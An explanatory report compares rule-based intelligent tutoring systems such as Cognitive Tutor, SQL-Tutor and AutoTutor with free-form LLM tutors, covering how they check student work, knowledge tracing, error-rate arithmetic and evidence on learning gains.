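# Constrained tutors and free-form AI tutors: error rates, learning gains and lessons for high-stakes assistants

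## Two kinds of computer tutor, and how their errors and effects are measured

A computer tutor is a program that gives a student problems, responds to the student's work and offers help along the way. Educators have used computers for testing and routine drill since the 1960s. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) describes a more ambitious project, begun by a few researchers in the early 1970s, to try to imitate human tutors with artificial intelligence. The result was the intelligent tutoring system (ITS), which combines an estimate of what the student knows with a domain model, an explicit, machine-readable account of the subject (rules, constraints or a solver) that can check whether a step or an answer is right.

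A newer kind of tutor runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes its reply word by word from learned patterns. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, observe that most ITSs work like adaptive problem sets with feedback and hints, whereas the newer tutors hold a conversation and tend to rely on an LLM's default behaviour plus a carefully written prompt. Such a tutor is free-form if the LLM generates all its explanations, hints and judgements of student work, and nothing outside the model limits what it may assert. People who build assistants for patients, lawyers or employees have to choose between the same two designs or combine them. Tutoring is a good place to study that choice because researchers have built both kinds of tutor and measured what they do.

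### One wrong line of algebra

Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25 as the next line. The student has added 5 to 20 instead of subtracting it, and the line should read 3x = 15. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* calls the whole equation a task and each line a step.

The most basic check a domain model can make is whether this step preserves the solution. The original equation holds only when x = 5, and the student's line holds only when x = 25/3, so the step is wrong. *Adapting Mathematical Domain Reasoners* (2010) describes a test of this kind in Heeren and Jeuring's algebra software, which compares each submission with the line before it. The test works even on steps nobody anticipated, so it would accept an unusual but valid one such as 6x + 10 = 40.

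Identifying which mistake the student made requires more, usually a "buggy rule", which is a wrong procedure written into the program so that it can recognise the mistake. The published code of one working domain model, Advise-Me's *Domain.Math.Polynomial.BuggyRules* (2019), contains a rule for this slip. It turns an equation of the form a + b = c into a = c + b, so 3x + 5 = 20 becomes 3x = 20 + 5, which is the student's line. The feedback wording is in a separate file of fixed texts on Hackage, a public repository of Haskell code. For this rule, the student reads that the step is incorrect, followed by a description of moving a term to the other side without changing its sign. *Feedback services for stepwise exercises* (Heeren and Jeuring, 2014) deliberately separates the two jobs: the domain model returns a verdict, and the surrounding software decides how to present it.

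Students often combine several steps, and then there may be no single buggy rule that connects one line to the next. Van der Hoek, Jeuring and Bos (2025) try to solve this problem in *Buggy Rule Diagnosis for Combined Steps Through Final Answer Evaluation*. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turn 101 documented misconceptions into runnable procedures and argue that inferring the student's misconception matters more for a tutor than verifying correctness. General-purpose algebra software can usually determine whether an answer is right, but it is little help in finding out what went wrong because it often solves problems by methods that no student would use.

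Given the same two lines, an LLM instead takes in the problem, the student's work and the developer's instructions as one stretch of text, calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply might point out that 25 looks like 20 + 5 and ask the student what would undo the "+ 5". That is arguably better teaching than the fixed sentence, and the student can go on to ask why subtraction undoes addition, a question an equation tutor's designers may never have prepared for.

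Current models will get an equation this simple right nearly every time, but a free-form tutor doesn't have to compare the solutions of the two equations before it replies. The model generates the verdict, explanation and hint as one text, and if that text had congratulated the student, no other part of the tutor would have stopped it. Developers can have the model write out its working first, which often helps, though the working is also generated text. They can also pass the equation to a solver and treat the solver's result as final. That turns a free-form tutor into a hybrid tutor, in which a domain model or other program determines correctness and an LLM writes some or all of the words.

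### The parts of an intelligent tutoring system

Corbett and colleagues describe the classic ITS as having four parts, each involved in handling the wrong line. The student types 3x = 25 into the interface, which may be a plain editor or a spreadsheet with a graph. The domain model evaluates the line. The student model, a running record of what this student seems to know, lowers the estimated probability that the student has learned to subtract the same number from both sides. The teaching rules, which Corbett and colleagues call the pedagogical module, then determine how the program responds. It might turn the line red and wait, offer a hint, or choose an easier equation for the next problem.

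Hints usually come in a prepared order, from vague to explicit. VanLehn gives the example of a student who has turned 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20. The tutor first asks whether adding 2 and 3 was appropriate, then explains which operation takes precedence, and finally tells the student what line to enter. The program builds these hints by filling slots in prewritten templates with parts of the current problem. Its developers can therefore read every template before any student does, which is impossible with open-ended generation.

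A free-form tutor does not separate these parts. The LLM's only information about the student is the text of the conversation, and it uses the same generation process to check the algebra and to choose whether to give a hint or wait.

### What makes an answer verifiable

An answer is verifiable if a procedure independent of the writer can determine whether it is right. Nobody then has to trust the writer, whether a student or an LLM. For example, x = 25/3 is not a solution to 3x + 5 = 20, because substituting it into the left side gives 30.

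No such procedure exists for deciding whether an essay is persuasive. Two teachers can give it different marks, and a program can learn to imitate the marks of both. Any of the three can serve as the standard for comparison, but the comparison then measures agreement with a judge. Some smaller questions about the essay can still be verified, such as whether it exceeds the word limit or whether a quotation appears in the cited book.

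Even mathematics and other formal subjects raise questions that a program cannot settle. Heeren and Jeuring point out that in some formal domains no general procedure can decide whether two expressions are equivalent, and they give programming exercises as one example. Exercise writers can often get round this by limiting the steps a student may take, or by using a solution they already know. In the simplest algebra lesson, a program can determine that 3x = 25 is wrong, but whether the student would learn more from a hint or from another minute alone is a matter of judgement.

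Experts can disagree about correctness too. VanLehn's example is Sherlock, an ITS that taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment. Instructors at two bases classified the same actions differently because they put different values on troubleshooting time and replacement parts. Sherlock's messages therefore described what an action saved, what it cost and what some experts would do instead, without calling it wrong. A domain model guarantees consistency with what its developers wrote down, which may be one base's policy in fault-finding, though it comes close to truth in algebra.

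### Counting errors by answer, message or dialogue

A free-form tutor might take ten messages to lead a student to the correct solution of an equation, but wrongly tell the student in the fourth message to subtract 5 from one side only. The error rate is 0% if we count final answers, 10% if we count messages, and 100% if we count whole conversations, since the only one contains an error. A published error rate therefore means little until the reader knows which unit it counts. The final answer is probably the least informative unit for a tutor, because a student who remembers the fourth message has learned something false despite reaching the right answer.

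A simple formula connects the message rate to the dialogue rate. If each message contains an error with probability e, it is free of error with probability 1 − e. If the messages err independently of one another, all n messages in a dialogue are free of error with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance that the dialogue contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n.

A message error rate that sounds tolerable can still produce errors in many conversations. In a ten-message dialogue with e = 5%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With e = 0.14%, roughly one message in 700, it is 1 − 0.9986^10, or about 1.4%.

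Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, because they tend to cluster. A hard problem raises the risk of error in every message about it, and a false statement stays in the text from which the LLM produces its next reply, so later messages may build on it. With a 5% message error rate, a hundred dialogues of ten messages each contain 50 faulty messages. The share of dialogues with an error can then range from 5%, if the faulty messages fill five dialogues, to 50%, if each is in a different dialogue. The formula's 40% is near the top of that range, so it will overstate the share when errors cluster strongly. Dialogues also vary in length, and the longest may well belong to the students who are struggling most.

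### Coverage and the two mistakes of a checker

A tutor can keep its error rate low by saying very little, so error rates should be reported alongside coverage, the share of requests that a system answers instead of refusing or falling back on fixed text. An equation tutor, for example, has poor coverage of questions about why solving for x is useful. Corbett and colleagues give limited coverage as one practical reason why most intelligent tutoring systems coach students through problems instead of conversing with them. A dialogue breaks down when the program cannot interpret a question, but on a prepared problem the program can always give some advice about the next step.

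Designers can also put a checker between the LLM and the student. The checker can be a program, a second model or a person, and it accepts or rejects each message before the student sees it. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong messages that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct messages that it rejects. A checker that rejected every message would make no false acceptances, but its coverage would be zero.

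A domain model can make the same two mistakes when it judges a student's work. A search through the rules may find no match for a step, and *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) gives two possible reasons: the space of possible solutions is too complex to search, or nobody wrote a buggy rule for that error. According to VanLehn, the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, an ITS for high schools, treats unrecognised steps as incorrect, on the assumption that it can recognise every correct one. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, treats them as correct, because students sometimes find correct solutions that its authors did not think of. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor's policy risks false rejections, and SQL-Tutor's risks false acceptances. A tutor could also admit that it does not recognise a step, but it would then judge fewer steps.

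### Measuring what students learned

A tutor can make no errors and still teach nothing, so researchers also measure learning gains. They usually express a gain as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread. If tutored students average 76 on a test, a comparison group averages 70 and the SD is 15, the effect size is 6/15, or 0.4 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would put the average tutored student at about the 66th percentile of the comparison group. Corbett and colleagues explain that at 2 SD, 98% of the tutored students would score high enough to be in the top half of the comparison group. They also warn that the measure depends on the sample. If the SD were 10, the same six-point difference would be an effect of 0.6 SD, so a trial among students of similar ability can report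 a larger effect from the same gain.

What the test measures matters at least as much. Students leave a record of solved problems, but schools want them to gain knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. Corbett and colleagues conclude that an evaluation must ultimately look at how well students solve problems on their own, outside the tutor. Without such an unaided test, a student who pastes 3x + 5 = 20 into a chat window and copies out x = 5 looks the same as one who has learned to solve equations. The same problem arises with older tutors, where VanLehn reports that students commonly click through the hints until the last one gives them the step. Students also forget some of what they learn, so a test several weeks later may give a different result from one on the same afternoon.

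The same tutor can have a large or small effect size depending on what the comparison group did. If those students got no help, the gain includes the benefit of spending more time on algebra. A textbook with the same problems is a harder comparison, because the difference includes only what the feedback and hints add to reading and practice. Other software is harder still. If both groups do the same exercises on a computer and only one has an LLM to talk to, the difference is what the conversation adds, which could be small even if both groups learned a lot. Against a human tutor, an effect of zero might be an excellent result. VanLehn concludes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that human tutors and one class of tutoring systems are about equally effective, so a trial comparing the two would be expected to show almost no difference.

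The groups may also differ in ways other than the tutor. Corbett and colleagues introduced their algebra tutor into Pittsburgh high schools together with a reformed curriculum, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

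## Cognitive Tutor: checking each step against written rules

The algebra tutor that Corbett and colleagues brought to Pittsburgh grew out of an attempt to test ACT*, a psychological theory that John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1982. According to ACT*, a skill such as solving equations consists of many small rules that connect a goal and a situation to an action, and people learn the rules by using them to solve problems. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) explain in *Cognitive Tutors* that they built their first tutors mainly to see whether students would learn if a program got them to act as the rules specify. In 1983 they began work on a tutor for geometry proofs and another for LISP, a programming language.

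The group later worked with Kenneth Koedinger to build algebra tutors around the problems that the Pittsburgh schools wanted to teach. Corbett (2002), in *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I*, reports that more than 125,000 students at about 700 sites took the algebra and geometry courses in the 2001–02 school year. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reports that about 500,000 US students used Cognitive Tutors each year. Carnegie Learning, a Pittsburgh company, sells the courses and now calls the software MATHia.

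### Writing a skill down as rules

The domain model is made up of production rules. Each rule has an IF part, which describes a goal and a situation, and a THEN part, which gives an action. In Corbett's example, if the equation has the form X + a = b and the goal is to find X, the action is to subtract a from both sides. If we treat 3x as the X, the rule applies to 3x + 5 = 20 and produces 3x = 15. A second rule then divides both sides by the number in front of x, which gives x = 5.

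Some actions happen only in the student's head, and the rules have to represent those too. Aleven describes a small model for adding fractions in which the first rule picks a common denominator and records three subgoals, without writing anything on the screen. The subgoals are to convert each of the two fractions and then add them. Later rules carry out these subgoals, which lets the program follow a student whether they fill in the numerators or the denominators first.

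A buggy rule has the same form as a correct one, but its author has marked it as wrong. For example, a student adding 1/6 and 3/8 may add 6 and 8 and use 14 as the common denominator. One rule in Aleven's model reproduces this mistake. Because its name contains the word "BUG", the program treats any step the rule produces as an error.

The same model has to accept every sensible denominator, including 24, 48 and even 624. Listing them all is impossible, and a rule that picked a multiple at random would almost never match the student's choice. Aleven's rule instead accepts the number the student typed if both original denominators divide it. In effect, it checks a condition instead of predicting a step. Constraint-based tutors such as SQL-Tutor do all their checking in roughly this way.

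### Following a student through an equation

Model tracing compares the student's work with the rules. After each step, the program runs its rules on the current state of the problem and generates every next step they allow. If a correct rule produces the student's step, the program accepts the step and records the rule. If a buggy rule produces it, the program rejects the step and displays that rule's message. If no rule produces it, the program rejects the step without an explanation.

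Suppose a small equation tutor has the two correct rules above and one buggy rule, which adds the number instead of subtracting it. For 3x + 5 = 20, it would respond as follows.

| Student's next line | Rule that produces it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3x = 15 | Subtract 5 from both sides | Accept |
| 3x = 25 | Buggy rule: add 5 to the right side | Reject and name the mistake |
| 3x = 14 | None | Reject without explanation |
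| 6x + 10 = 40 | None | Reject, although the line is valid |

In the last row, model tracing differs from Heeren and Jeuring's equivalence test, which would accept 6x + 10 = 40. Model tracing checks whether the tutor's authors expected the step. In return, it identifies the piece of knowledge behind each step it accepts, which an equivalence test alone cannot do.

If a student asks for a hint, the program takes it from a correct rule that applies to the current line. Corbett describes three levels of hint. For this equation, the first might be to get 3x by itself, the second to undo the addition by doing the opposite on both sides, and the third to subtract 5 from both sides and write 3x = 15.

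Sometimes one line of a student's work fits two rules. A student who turns x + 2 = 4 into x = 2 may have subtracted 2 or may have wrongly divided 4 by 2. The original LISP tutor displayed a menu when it could not tell which of several plans a student was following, but menus interrupt the work and do little to catch a lucky mistake. The program therefore needs to treat a correct step as evidence, but not proof, that the student knows a rule.

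### Estimating whether the student knows a rule

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, supplied the method that Cognitive Tutors use. For each rule, the program keeps a probability L that the student knows it and revises L whenever the student has a chance to apply the rule. The calculation needs three more numbers:

- the slip rate s, the chance that a student who knows the rule gets the step wrong anyway
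- the guess rate g, the chance that a student who does not know the rule gets the step right
- the learning rate t, the chance that a student who does not know the rule learns it on this occasion

Take L = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, and imagine 100 students who fit this description. Forty know the rule, and 36 of them get the step right. Sixty do not know it, and 12 of them get it right by guessing. Of the 48 students with a correct step, 36 know the rule, so the probability rises from 0.4 to 36/48, or 0.75. In symbols, as van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets them out, the revised probability after a correct step is

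L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g],

and after an incorrect step it is

L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)].

The program then allows for learning during the step itself:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)t.

With t = 0.15, the correct step gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A wrong step would have given 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, which the learning term raises to about 0.22.

Corbett gives 0.95 as the usual threshold for mastery. In this example, two correct steps in a row take the estimate just past it. A student who gets the first step wrong needs three correct steps afterwards, which raise the estimate to 0.62, 0.90 and 0.98. The tutor keeps choosing problems that exercise unmastered rules until the student has passed the threshold on every rule in the section.

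These results depend heavily on the three rates. Van de Sande shows that the slip and guess rates must add up to less than 1, since otherwise a correct step would lower the estimate. With the numbers above, the learning rate also cannot exceed 0.875, because above that a wrong step would always raise the estimate.

Corbett reports an evaluation of knowledge tracing with 25 students who used a programming tutor. Based on their work in the tutor, the method predicted that they would average 86% on a later test without the tutor, and they averaged 81%. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.66. Across several studies, the estimates tended to be slightly too high, apparently because some students had learned shallow rules that worked in the tutor but failed on the test. Researchers have since tried other estimators, including LLMs, but knowledge tracing has the advantage that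 anyone can redo the calculation by hand.

Corbett also describes a small experiment on whether the estimates are useful. Ten students worked through a fixed set of 30 programming problems, and 12 others did the same set plus any extra problems they needed to reach mastery. The second group averaged 42 problems but spent only 15% more time, and it scored 85% on the test, compared with 68% for the first group.

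The rules may be wrong about how students think, and the tutor's records can reveal this. If students keep failing at steps that supposedly require only a rule they have mastered, the rules probably leave out a skill. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) describes several such discoveries. In one, the records showed that combining single-operation expressions into a longer one was a separate difficulty in algebra. Students learned more from a revised tutor that let them practice this skill.

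### What students gained in the early trials

The first results were encouraging but uneven. In 1984 Anderson's group taught a short LISP course in which all students attended the same lectures and did the same exercises, some with the tutor and others in an ordinary programming environment. Anderson and colleagues report that the tutor group finished 30% faster and scored 43% better on the final test. In a high school trial in 1986–87, geometry students with their own computer gained 14 points, more than one standard deviation, on an 80-point test of proofs. Students who shared a computer gained only 4 points, and their difference from the comparison classes was not statistically significant.

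Correct rules were evidently not enough to make students learn. An algebra tutor tried in 1987–88 produced no gain. Anderson and colleagues attribute this mainly to its display, which broke equations into boxes that looked nothing like the line-by-line algebra on the paper test. A later geometry tutor helped only the students of a teacher who had worked closely with the project. Those students averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. The same teacher's students without the tutor averaged just over three, as did other teachers' students with or without it.

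Two other experiments help show how much a tutor's words matter. The first compared four versions of the LISP tutor. One corrected errors immediately, one flagged them and let the student carry on, one commented only when asked, and one reported only whether the finished program was right. Students who used the first three versions scored 55%, 55% and 58% on tests. Those who used the fourth scored 43% and failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Immediate correction saved a lot of time but did not raise scores more than the other kinds of help.

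In the second experiment, some students received explanations of their errors and others learned only that a step was wrong. Students who received explanations fixed the error at the first attempt 65% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. But the two groups then scored about the same on a quiz (90% with explanations, 91% without) and on the final exam (76% with, 80% without). Anderson and colleagues conclude that learning depended mainly on which exercises students solved and understood.

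Jean McKendree, however, rewrote the geometry tutor's messages to fit particular problems, and the new messages raised students' final achievement. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the LISP students had enough practice to catch up without explanations, whereas the geometry students did not. Good explanations can therefore help, but the early trials give little reason to expect that more fluent wording alone would teach students much more. In one study with the algebra tutor, students did slightly better with terse messages than with longer ones in more natural English, though the difference was not significant.

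### The RAND trial

A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led by John Pane, ran the largest test of the algebra course from 2007 to 2010 under ordinary school conditions. Sales, Prihar and colleagues report in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* that the trial included nearly 20,000 students in seven states, about 13,300 in 70 high schools and 5,900 in 76 middle schools. The RAND team paired similar schools and randomly assigned one school in each pair to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, while the other kept its existing curriculum. Students took a standardized algebra test before and after the course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

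In the first year, the estimated effect was close to zero in middle schools and slightly negative in high schools, and neither result was statistically significant. In the second year, it was about 0.2 SD at both levels, but only the high school result was statistically significant, perhaps because there were fewer middle school students. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the trial. IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* equates 0.2 SD with a move from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

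Even that result is open to some doubt. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, gives the high school trial its top rating for design. Yet its *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) does not mark the high school difference as statistically significant in either year. The Clearinghouse's reviews of the middle school trial differ on whether the two groups were similar enough to compare.

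Teachers' growing familiarity with the tutor may explain the improvement between years. More than a decade before the trial, Anderson and colleagues had noticed that teachers took about a year to become comfortable with a tutor and that achievement gains appeared in the second year. Students in the trial spent two days a week on the software and three in lessons built around the same curriculum, so the trial measured a combined effect of 0.2 SD and could not isolate the software's contribution.

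Many students also did not use the software as its designers intended. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined the program's records from the trial and found that students often left sections without mastering them. Knowledge tracing can identify students who need more practice, but the school controls whether they get it.

The effect also varied a good deal between questions, and a single average effect size cannot show whether a course helped with one part of algebra and hurt another. Sales and colleagues found that in the first year, high school students in the Cognitive Tutor group did worse than the comparison group on several questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. These deficits disappeared in the second year, when the group did better on questions about the graphs of functions.

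### Why the test changes the answer

An effect of 0.2 SD looks small beside the gains from the early geometry trial and the usual summaries of the field. VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments gives an average effect of 0.76 SD for systems that respond to each step and 0.79 SD for human tutors, both compared with teaching the same material without tutoring. Corbett had earlier put the benefit of the best human tutors at 2 SD and judged Cognitive Tutors to be at least half as effective. He credited model tracing alone with about 1 SD and estimated that knowledge tracing could add up to another 0.5 SD. The two averages in VanLehn's review are close largely because the benefit of human tutoring was much smaller than people had believed.

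Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 controlled evaluations. On tests that researchers or teachers had written for the evaluation, the average effect was 0.73 SD, which would move an average student to about the 77th percentile. On standardized tests it was 0.13 SD, which would move the same student to about the 55th. Corbett's figures for the algebra course show the same pattern. Students scored about 100% higher than similar students in traditional classes on tests of problem solving and of moving between equations, tables and graphs, but only about 15% higher on standardized tests.

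Locally written tests tend to contain the kinds of problem that the tutor teaches. They fairly measure whether students learned those problems, so the larger effects shouldn't be dismissed as inflated, but they are a poor measure of how well students know the subject. Standardized tests cover more of it. The algebra test in the RAND trial, for example, included questions on geometry and quadratic equations. Some of the difference in effect size may also come from the setting, since a standardized test is the natural choice for a year-long trial in many schools, where teachers and attendance vary more than in a laboratory. Someone deciding whether to buy a tutor for a school district should probably expect an effect closer to 0.2 SD than to 0.7.

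### Valid steps without a rule, and hints without effort

How often model tracing rejects correct work depends on the subject and on how thoroughly the tutor's developers have explored it. Some later versions of the LISP tutor let students write a whole program before receiving feedback, so a student could finish one that the rules could not produce. The tutor ran these unrecognised programs on test cases and accepted any that worked. Anderson and colleagues report that only about 5% of them did.

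This figure is the share of unrecognised solutions that were correct. It differs from the false rejection rate defined earlier, which we can't calculate without knowing how many correct programs the rules did recognise. The remedy was a second, independent check, which accepted unusual correct solutions without requiring a new rule for each one. An equation tutor could do the same with an equivalence test, although it could not identify the rule behind an unusual line or update its estimate of what the student knows.

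Hints create a different problem, since students can click through to the last one and copy the step it gives. The designers included this hint because a student working alone could otherwise get stuck permanently. Koedinger and Aleven point out that it turns the step into a worked example, which a student might learn from. Many students don't learn from it in practice, though. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which students who overused hints learned little, and note that others refused help even when they needed it. Some found the vague first hints so annoying that they stopped asking.

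Their main defence is to link hints to knowledge tracing. If students can leave a section only by eventually solving its problems without help, those who click through the hints just get more problems. This incentive is sensible, but it works only where schools enforce mastery, and the RAND records suggest that many did not. Koedinger and Aleven quote an earlier review's conclusion about hints that "help helps, but only so much." Error messages are limited too. Corbett describes an eye-tracking study in which students often didn't read the messages or even notice them.

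### The cost of writing the rules

Aleven repeats an estimate that building one hour of instruction with an intelligent tutoring system takes 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled work. At that rate, a course with 60 hours at the computer would take 12,000 to 18,000 hours, or roughly six to nine years of one person's full-time work. That is at most 11 minutes per student for 100,000 algebra students, but 60 to 90 hours per student for a specialist course with 200. The building time is therefore a minor obstacle in algebra, but it leaves most subjects without a tutor.

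The estimate is old, and later projects took less time. Corbett reports just over 100 hours of work per hour of classroom activity for three middle school mathematics courses, including writing the textbook, training teachers and evaluating the results. He thought a shortage of people trained to analyse and model students' thinking might limit growth more than money would.

Authoring tools reduce the need for such specialists. In *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009) present example-tracing tutors, which compare a student's work with generalized examples of solved problems instead of with rules. The tutor's author demonstrates the acceptable paths through a problem, and the software stores them as a graph. This requires no programming, but a graph suits problems with a fairly fixed structure. When the steps vary a lot from one problem to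 the next, the author may have to write rules instead.

*AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes a system of the same name that is designed to learn the rules from a teacher. The teacher first solves a problem on the screen. Suppose the problem is 4/5 × 8/3 and the teacher enters 15 as the denominator. AI2T searches for calculations that give 15 and finds 5 × 3, but 4 + 8 + 3 would also work. The teacher can click on the 5 and the 3 to show which numbers were used. AI2T then tries new problems, and the teacher marks each step it proposes as right or wrong. It uses these marks to work out when each calculation applies. For example, fractions should be converted to a common denominator before adding them but not before multiplying. AI2T also gives every proposed step a certainty score.

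The result is an explicit program that behaves consistently once training ends. Weitekamp and colleagues judged each program by its completeness, the share of situations in which it accepted every correct next step and no incorrect one. They tested the programs on 100 new problems per topic. Eight of ten participants built programs that reached 100% for adding three-digit numbers, and five of ten did so for fraction arithmetic. Participants took a median of 22 minutes on each topic. Six of the ten had little or no programming experience. With an earlier version, only two of eight participants reached 100% in fractions.

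These times are not comparable with 200 to 300 hours because the participants did only part of the work. The researchers supplied the screen layouts, and the participants wrote no conceptual hints or error messages. Both topics were also from elementary arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the correct procedure.

The failures are more worrying than the narrow scope. Participants stopped training when they believed their tutor was complete, and for fractions half of them were wrong. Two of their tutors scored only about 40%. The researchers could detect this because they already had a correct fraction tutor to compare against. A teacher building the first tutor for a new topic would have no such reference and would need to rely on the certainty scores. Four participants used those scores to decide when to stop, and three of them reached 100% in both topics, but half of the participants had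 not noticed the scores.

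## SQL-Tutor and AutoTutor: judging freer answers without generating text

A model-tracing tutor accepts only the steps its rules produce, so its developers must anticipate how students will solve each kind of problem. Two projects in the 1990s relaxed this requirement. SQL-Tutor, from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, checks the student's solution largely regardless of how the student reached it. AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, lets students explain things in their own words. Both programs select from messages that people wrote in advance, rather than composing text as an LLM does.

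### Testing a database query against constraints

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed constraint-based modelling in 1992, based on the observation that all correct solutions to a problem obey the same principles of the subject, however students reach them. Each constraint expresses one such principle as a relevance condition, which describes when the principle applies, and a satisfaction condition, which describes what must then be true. If a solution meets the relevance condition but not the satisfaction condition, the program has found an error.

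Antonija Mitrovic, who taught database courses at Canterbury, began building SQL-Tutor on this idea in 1995. Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2015) explain in *Implementing CBM* that the database language SQL suited the idea because no fixed procedure turns a request in English into a query, and a request often has several correct queries.

Suppose a database contains a table of films, and the student has to list the titles of those made after 2000. The author's stored solution is

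SELECT title FROM film WHERE year > 2000

and the student writes

SELECT title FROM film WHERE year >= 2001

A simplified constraint for this case might be:

- Relevance condition: the stored solution requires a whole-number column to be greater than some number n, and the student's query has a condition on the same column.
- Satisfaction condition: the student's condition is either "greater than n" or "at least n + 1".

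The student's query satisfies this constraint. If the student had written year >= 2000, the constraint would still be relevant, but the query would violate it. The program would then display the attached message, perhaps a reminder to check whether films from 2000 belong in the list. The constraint isn't specific to films or the year 2000, so it works for any problem with such a comparison. Other constraints check the rest of the query, including its grammar, and the program accepts a query that violates no constraints. SQL-Tutor had about 400 constraints in 1998 and later grew to more than 700. To add a problem, an author needs to write only its text and one correct solution.

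Gaps in the constraints can make a checker reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The constraint above would reject `WHERE NOT year <= 2000`, which is correct, unless its author had allowed for that form. The checker also misses any mistake that no constraint covers.

### Correct solutions without a strategy

SQL-Tutor cannot solve the problems it sets. This saves its developers a great deal of work, but it also means that the program cannot generate the next step from a student's current attempt. It can point to the faulty part of a query, explain the violated principle, or reveal some or all of the stored solution, but it cannot tell the student which part to tackle first or whether a half-finished plan is promising. If a student starts putting one query inside another and the stored solution combines two tables, a piece of that solution may not help to finish the student's version.

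The method also needs solutions that show enough of the student's work to check. An SQL query contains many of the student's decisions, but a final answer such as x = 5 shows almost none of the algebra behind it.

Mitrovic and her colleagues first evaluated SQL-Tutor in 1998 with volunteers and no control group. The more often a constraint had applied to a student's work, the less likely the student was to violate it, and the decline followed a smooth curve. This suggests that the constraints correspond to things students learn, but it doesn't show how much of the learning the tutor caused. Mitrovic and Ohlsson count 16 studies that support the tutor's effectiveness. Many of the studies they describe compare versions of the tutor with each other, so they are more useful for designing feedback than for estimating what the tutor adds to ordinary practice on a database.

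In one of these experiments, students learned faster from messages about the principles they had violated than from other levels of feedback. In another, adding messages that confirmed correct work let students make the same improvement in half the time. In the LISP experiments, too, better help had made practice more efficient without raising final scores.

### Coaxing out an expected answer

SQL-Tutor's students still had to write in a formal language. Art Graesser's group at Memphis wanted a tutor that could discuss *why* something happens, and launched AutoTutor in 1997 after analysing about 100 hours of human tutoring. Nye, Graesser and Hu (2014), in *AutoTutor and Family*, report that the human tutors, who had little training, rarely used sophisticated methods. They mostly had an answer in mind and helped the student supply the missing parts. A program could imitate this without understanding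 every possible sentence, because it only had to recognise parts of a stored answer.

*AutoTutor's Coverage of Expectations during Tutorial Dialogue* (Graesser, Olney and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a head-on collision between a light car and a heavy truck. The student has to explain which vehicle experiences the greater force and which undergoes the greater change in motion. The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass. For this question, the researchers wrote an ideal answer, three "expectations" (points a good answer should include) and five misconceptions, along with hints and prompts for each expectation.

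When the student types an answer, AutoTutor compares it with these points and selects an expectation that is still missing. It usually starts by asking the student to say more, then gives a hint, and then a prompt that leaves out one important word, such as "equal" in a sentence about the two forces. It chooses the prompt whose missing word would most improve the answer's match with the expectation. If the student still doesn't make the point, AutoTutor states it and moves on. A question with many expectations can take 30 to 100 turns.

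### How AutoTutor matches sentences

The matching relied mainly on latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method that represents each word as a list of numbers. AutoTutor's developers calculated 300 numbers per word from a textbook, articles and the tutor's own script. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To compare two sentences, the program adds up the lists for the words in each and calculates the cosine of the angle between the totals:

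cos(E, I) = (E · I) / (|E| |I|),

where E is the expectation and I is the student's input. With two numbers in place of 300, suppose the expectation is (3, 4). An input of (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and an input of (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60. If the threshold is 0.7, AutoTutor counts the point as made only in the first case. Actual thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 in different versions. A lower threshold accepts more wrong answers, and a higher one rejects more right ones.

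LSA adds up the words in a sentence, which discards their order. One listed misconception in the collision problem is that heavier objects accelerate faster than lighter ones under the same force. If a student swaps "heavier" and "lighter", the sentence becomes correct, but LSA still scores it as a perfect match with the misconception because the total is the same. Negation causes similar problems. LSA can also reject correct paraphrases. A student who writes that both vehicles "push just as hard" has made the point about equal forces, but may score below the threshold because the wording is so different from the author's.

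Graesser and colleagues tested the matching by asking a physicist to rate how well 125 student responses expressed particular expectations. The correlation between the ratings and the LSA scores was only 0.29, so the scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in the ratings. Counting shared words correlated better with the ratings, at 0.39. LSA was more useful on whole essays, where its correlation with experts' grades was about 0.50, compared with about 0.65 between two experts.

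Accuracy also varied widely across expectations. The correlation with expert judgements was 0.67 for the statement that force equals mass times acceleration, but 0.12 for the statement that a larger object accelerates less under the same force. The team examined dozens of properties of the expectations and found only two weak predictors of accuracy, so someone writing material for the tutor could hardly predict which expectations the program would misjudge.

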